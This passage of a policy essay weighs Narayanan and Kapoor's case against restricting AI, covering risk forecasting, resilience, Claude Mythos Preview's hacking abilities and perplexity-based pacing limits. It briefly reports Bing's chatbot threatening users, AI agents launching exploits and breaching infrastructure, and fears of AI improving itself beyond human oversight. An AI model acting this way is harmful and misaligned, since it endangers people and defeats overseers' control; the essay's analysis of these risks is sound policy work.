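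The comparison with COVID-19 is a good answer to anyone who is reassured by a lack of proof. It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote of governments in 2024, "Our view isn't that they should do nothing." Alexander acknowledges that they never explicitly recommend ignoring speculative risks, and that the AI Futures team is interpreting them that way. Epidemiologists also had earlier pandemics to compare COVID-19 with and daily case counts, and people forecasting AI extinction have no equivalent. Alexander replies that many people dismissed the danger of COVID-19 as speculative anyway. That is a fair point about how people misuse the word, but it doesn't make up for the missing data.

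### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument does not depend on any forecast being wrong. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." A ban on releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would deprive many companies and users of something valuable. A government would have to justify that loss to them, and a 3% estimate from some forecasters is a weak justification when others estimated 0.38%. They say that many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 did so because they found the official justifications unconvincing and thought the state was exceeding its authority.

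The principle is attractive but harder to apply than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. People can also reasonably reject a company's assurance that its new model is safe, and if the company is wrong, they may bear the harm without having agreed to the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor deal with this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. Many liberals would agree, but that is a value judgement that better evidence about AI could not establish. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't explain how much reasonable disagreement is enough to block a policy. If a few informed dissenters were enough, governments could pass very little environmental law.

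A reader who commented on the 2024 essay objected that uncertainty about existential risk also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident about how restrictions would affect it? The reader accepted that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do good if the risk is high.

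This is a serious problem for the claim that restrictions would make things worse, which needs evidence of its own. It is less of a problem for the argument from legitimacy, which is about what a government should do when it doesn't know. By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had partly accepted this objection. They acknowledged large uncertainties about the effects of every option, including inaction, and asked for policies that would remain "helpful, or at least not harmful" if their main assumptions turned out to be false.

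### Better numbers, or different ones

Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the tournament study, was working at Metaculus when the 2024 essay appeared. She defended putting probabilities on unprecedented events, arguing that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "negligible", which readers can interpret very differently. Probabilities also let people track how opinion changes. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. Their forecast rose to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while published commentary was still contradictory. Russia invaded on 24 February.

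Hickman also imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. The error supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

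Numbers therefore make reasoning easier to check, but it is less clear that they make people who forecast extinction accountable. The Ukraine question had an answer within three months, whereas no one would survive to be credited for a correct forecast of human extinction. Hickman suggests tracking who is repeatedly wrong in short-term forecasts about AI, but the tournament's later results give little reason to think this would identify the best judges of long-term risk.

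Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology accepts much of the complaint about probabilities and proposes asking experts for more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) describes a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A natural estimate of the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But only one side is known to have a star, so Belief, his term for the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank, so Plausibility, the share of outcomes that the evidence against has not ruled out, is 4/6. The difference between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

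An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% might have complete information, with a quarter of it pointing towards catastrophe, or might have evidence that amounts to 0.1% in favour and 0.3% against, with ignorance making up the other 99.6%. A government would want to know which of these lies behind the estimate. The difference also changes the result when analysts combine opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if the rest of each answer is ignorance, but a standard method gives about 4% if the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen.

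Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. This takes little effort and would make the basis of an expert's number much clearer. The original problem would remain, because the answers would still be personal judgements, and Lohn says policymakers should be equally sceptical of them. The approach also does not favour Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion. In the case with 99.6% ignorance, they could point to a Belief of 0.1%, and an advocate of precaution could point to a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn expects that Plausibility figures this high may lead governments to act more aggressively.

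### Does demanding evidence cause delay?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote *AI Snake Oil* as an example of a wider tendency to demand strong evidence before regulating. They argue that this demand can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to release it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a technology can look safe until its first disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did after nine successful flights. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation.

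Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. The researchers concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly. Their 15 goals include registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

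Narayanan and Kapoor support much of this. In their 2025 essay, they call for "evidence-seeking policies" and recommend transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The tobacco comparison fits them poorly, because cigarette companies disputed harms that scientists had already documented, whereas AI extinction has not happened. The comparison is a much better argument for making companies disclose what they know. The remaining disagreement is about substantive rules such as bans and licences, where even Casper and colleagues allow that waiting can be reasonable.

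Casper and colleagues are harder on *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that Narayanan wrote with 16 others. It said that governments should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before making heavy commitments. Casper and colleagues call its milestones "unworkably vague" and object that five of its authors, not including Narayanan, had not disclosed ties to industry.

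In July 2025 Narayanan and 19 other researchers, including most of the same group, published more specific proposals, this time with their industry positions listed. They acknowledged that interested parties have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and said policymakers should not remain idle while evidence is thin. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make large AI companies publicly disclose their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers from legal action. They also suggest "if-then" rules, which commit a government in advance to a response if a certain kind of evidence appears. People who disagree about whether a danger is real can still agree on such a rule. But it would work only if some warning came before the harm, and people worried about a sudden loss of control doubt that it would.

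Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather evidence and prepare now rather than wait for a catastrophe, but to reject restrictions on AI development whose justification depends on a high estimate of extinction risk. They allow for exceptions in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they write that restricting an activity because of anticipated harm can be warranted, but "the justification needs to be stronger", especially when a less restrictive measure would also deal with the risk. They do not say what evidence would be strong enough. In the same essay they complain that supporters of drastic intervention won't specify how far they would go. Those supporters could fairly ask Narayanan and Kapoor to be equally specific about what would change their minds.

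## Restricting models or building resilience: what released systems show

Narayanan and Kapoor take resilience, their alternative to restriction, from Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, legal scholars who described four ways to govern a new technology. Under risk analysis, a government estimates the danger in advance and regulates accordingly. Under precaution, it restricts the technology until someone shows that it is safe. Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. Resilience also deals with harm after it happens, but most of the work has to be done beforehand.

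Marchant and Stevens think risk analysis and precaution are poorly suited to AI, because a system's risks are hard to discover before people use it. Liability works better, but victims may struggle to prove what caused the harm, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay they sort resilience measures into four groups.

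| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets |
| Build the capacity to respond | Research funding, transparency rules, technical expertise in government |
| Prepare for particular harms | Early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection, AI tools for defenders |
| Spread AI and control over it | Open-weight releases, competition between developers, several regulators instead of one |

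Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of these resilience measures to help no matter what AI turns out to be. Spreading AI widely is the exception, because it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still favor doing so cautiously, while being ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a government that changed its mind could stop only later releases.

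### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation covers export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail to stop the people governments worry about most. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. States and rich companies can already afford to train such models, and falling costs will allow others to do the same.

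Law-abiding companies would obey restrictions on models, which would leave the market to a few developers. A flaw in one popular model would then expose every product built on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Windows. If a restricted model leaked, a society that had relied on restricting access would have few other defenses. Fewer researchers would also have the access they need to study safety.

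Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect developers to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and secure browsers work without that information. For biological weapons, they favor controlling materials and equipment, but the laboratory trial with novices supports this view only weakly.

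These are good arguments against trying to keep powerful AI scarce forever. They are weaker against a temporary restriction, which only has to delay attackers long enough for the benefits to outweigh its drawbacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor say the sceptics came together largely during the fight over SB 1047, by which time the safety camp was already well established. The California bill would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

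### Attackers do not wait for diffusion

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's economic effects so far, but not about its dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called "AI as Normal Technology" one of the wisest things written about AI. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. But Thompson thought AI was abnormally dangerous because models acquire abilities that their developers don't foresee, which could justify "extraordinary" rules to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous.

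Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguished their view of jobs, which rests on slow diffusion, from their view of misuse, which rests on the offence-defence balance.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of benchmarks is only a limited argument against restricting models, because criminals can use software that fails far too often for a hospital. If an attack succeeds against 5% of targets, and the outcomes are independent, someone who tries 100 targets has a 99% chance of breaking into at least one. Unreliability therefore slows adoption by companies far more than it hinders crime. A reader could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about bar exams and still want to restrict a model that is good at hacking. To answer that reader, they need evidence that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do.

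Most of Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence comes from the history of software security. Fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs, have for years found far more flaws than any person could. Although anyone could download these programs, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes were painful, with fifteen-year-olds bringing down major websites, and that government action might have reduced the damage. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI. The precedent is encouraging about the eventual balance between attackers and defenders, but much less so about the years before it is reached.

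Narayanan and Kapoor also consider a government intervention extraordinary if it is precautionary, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger its justification must be. SB 1047 was precautionary and put the burden on developers, but it went through the normal legislative process.

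Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary testing before release low on this scale and call chip export controls modest. They object much more strongly to licences for models and bans on open weights, which they fear governments would keep and extend to the next technology. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

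### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had autonomously found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first.

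The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, described it as a step up from earlier models, with a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

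The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations disclosed 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

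A general distrust of benchmarks is harder to justify for hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to improve quickly at tasks like this, where a computer can check whether an attack works. The tests also use real flaws in real software, so they are much closer to the actual job than a bar exam is to legal practice, though they mostly leave out defenders who notice an intrusion and respond. Even so, Epoch concluded that if these hacking abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

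OpenAI later took a similar approach. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* that the company's Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

Glasswing combined restriction with resilience, since Anthropic kept the model from most people to help defenders prepare. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access, and urges policymakers to treat such models as a national security risk. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient. Their objections to state power don't apply, because no government imposed the restriction. Their worry about concentration does, because a private company decided who would get early access, and a small hospital was unlikely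 to be included.

### How long a restriction lasts

In the same May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at "at most a few months". Later measurements roughly agree. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. American government testers at CAISI found that one of these models, GLM-5.2, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

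With a lag of that length, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead when it appeared.

In June, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people. Even if that is right, a delay can still help, because six months is long enough to fix many known flaws, though not to replace a hospital's old equipment. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). How much a delay helps depends on how much organisations prepare during it, which is a reason to fund resilience alongside any restriction.

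Building resilience also requires getting security fixes to users quickly. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

### Attacks in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) has some of the best data on what attackers have done. Greig (2026), summarising it for The Record, reports that attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about two thirds higher. Google's researchers attributed the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in attacks on flaws that vendors didn't know about. They think AI may have made it easier to study a published fix and attack people who haven't installed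 it.

Some attacks now need very little human effort. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an AI system that attacked already patched flaws with no human input. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure.

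This evidence doesn't show how much harm AI has added. Disclosures of new flaws doubled between January and August, to more than 10,000 a month, so attackers had more to choose from. A count of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the damage, and five Swiss cases are too few to give a success rate. No one can tell what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

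The data support Kapoor and Narayanan's advice about where to spend money. If attackers mostly exploit flaws that already have fixes, installing those fixes faster will stop many attacks. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) similarly describes research in which AI made attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the methods defenders already face. But the data give little support to the 2025 essay's more optimistic claim that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders. Finding a flaw only protects people once they install the fix, and attackers seem to be getting better at exploiting the delay.

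### The weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government and would not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

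Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use. One weakened a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked only against a reduced version of a common cipher. The company's policy seems to depend on whether publication would put existing systems at risk, which is a much narrower restriction than withholding a whole model or stopping the research.

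Secrecy in December was useful because a replacement already existed. Cryptographers had developed the post-quantum standards for a different threat, and they turned out to help against this one too, which is the kind of benefit Narayanan and Kapoor hope resilience will bring. Their doubts about restriction also apply, because if two companies found weaknesses independently, a third developer or a foreign government could do the same, and secrecy may not last long. The companies themselves noted that laboratories outside America are also doing research. But publishing the methods at once would have helped attackers while most of the internet still used the old cryptography.

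### Limits based on a capability measure

By the time a company withholds a model or a discovery, it has already built something dangerous. Some researchers want to slow development before that point, which requires a measure of capability. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to each piece of text that came next. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely continuations.

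Pachocki suggested that developers commit not to go below a given perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches an agreed milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and welcomes shared measures that would help companies slow down together. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks limits based on loss have drawbacks that other measures would have to make up for.

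Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. They call slowing down "extremely necessary and urgent" and think a perplexity limit would be good, though not the best option.

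A pacing limit has to track the abilities that would let AI speed up its own development, and companies must not be able to evade it easily. It doesn't have to predict which jobs AI will change, so it matters less that perplexity has even less to do with real work than a bar exam does. But perplexity tracks those abilities imperfectly, and companies could evade a limit based on it fairly easily. The case for combining perplexity with other measures is therefore much stronger than the case for using it alone.

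Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures that are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to watch, because they describe what people are doing with AI, which test scores can't show. They track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

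### Three replies from the safety side

Advocates of restriction can accept that it delays attackers by only months and still think those months decisive. If AI is speeding up AI research, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, six months covers more progress than it used to, so attackers who lag by the same amount of time are further behind in ability. Companies could also use the time to improve their monitoring. This is a good argument for a short delay with a definite purpose, but a weaker one for a permanent licensing system, which would need new justification each time the delay ended.

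They can also point out that governments have not paid for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree. They call the American record "underwhelming" and explain that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They recommend getting better at ordinary policymaking, which is sensible but does not protect a school whose network is vulnerable now. A weak government would also find strict nonproliferation difficult, though. Nuclear nonproliferation took treaties, inspectors and decades of diplomacy, even though enriched uranium is hard to get.

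The hardest objection to answer is that some harms allow no recovery. Nobody can bring back the victims of an engineered pandemic the way a company restores its files after a cyberattack, and a society that had permanently lost control of its AI could not adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor's version of resilience includes prevention, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not a terrorist used AI. This is a good answer for routes to disaster that people have already identified. For the unforeseen abilities that worry Thompson, they rely on early warning, including open-world evaluations, and on several layers of defence. Whether that is enough depends on how much warning there is, and the evidence from cybersecurity does not show how much to expect.

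### Measures both sides support

The two camps agree on many policies that don't depend on which of them is right. In a joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team call for developers of the most advanced AI to be open about their safety measures and to publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. They also want regular independent audits during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and legal protection for outside safety researchers. They want governments to build the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing and to watch for rapid progress that a company keeps secret.

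American states have turned some of this into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Starting in January 2027, New York will require published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. At the federal level, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May that they had yet to see concrete action on transparency, audits or protection for researchers. Governments have built some expertise, as the tests by AISI and CAISI show.

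Until the Illinois audits begin, outside scrutiny depends largely on what companies allow. Anthropic decided which evidence to redact, but it let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, and Anthropic's competitors could give it too, so a law that requires audits will also have to settle who decides what the public may read.
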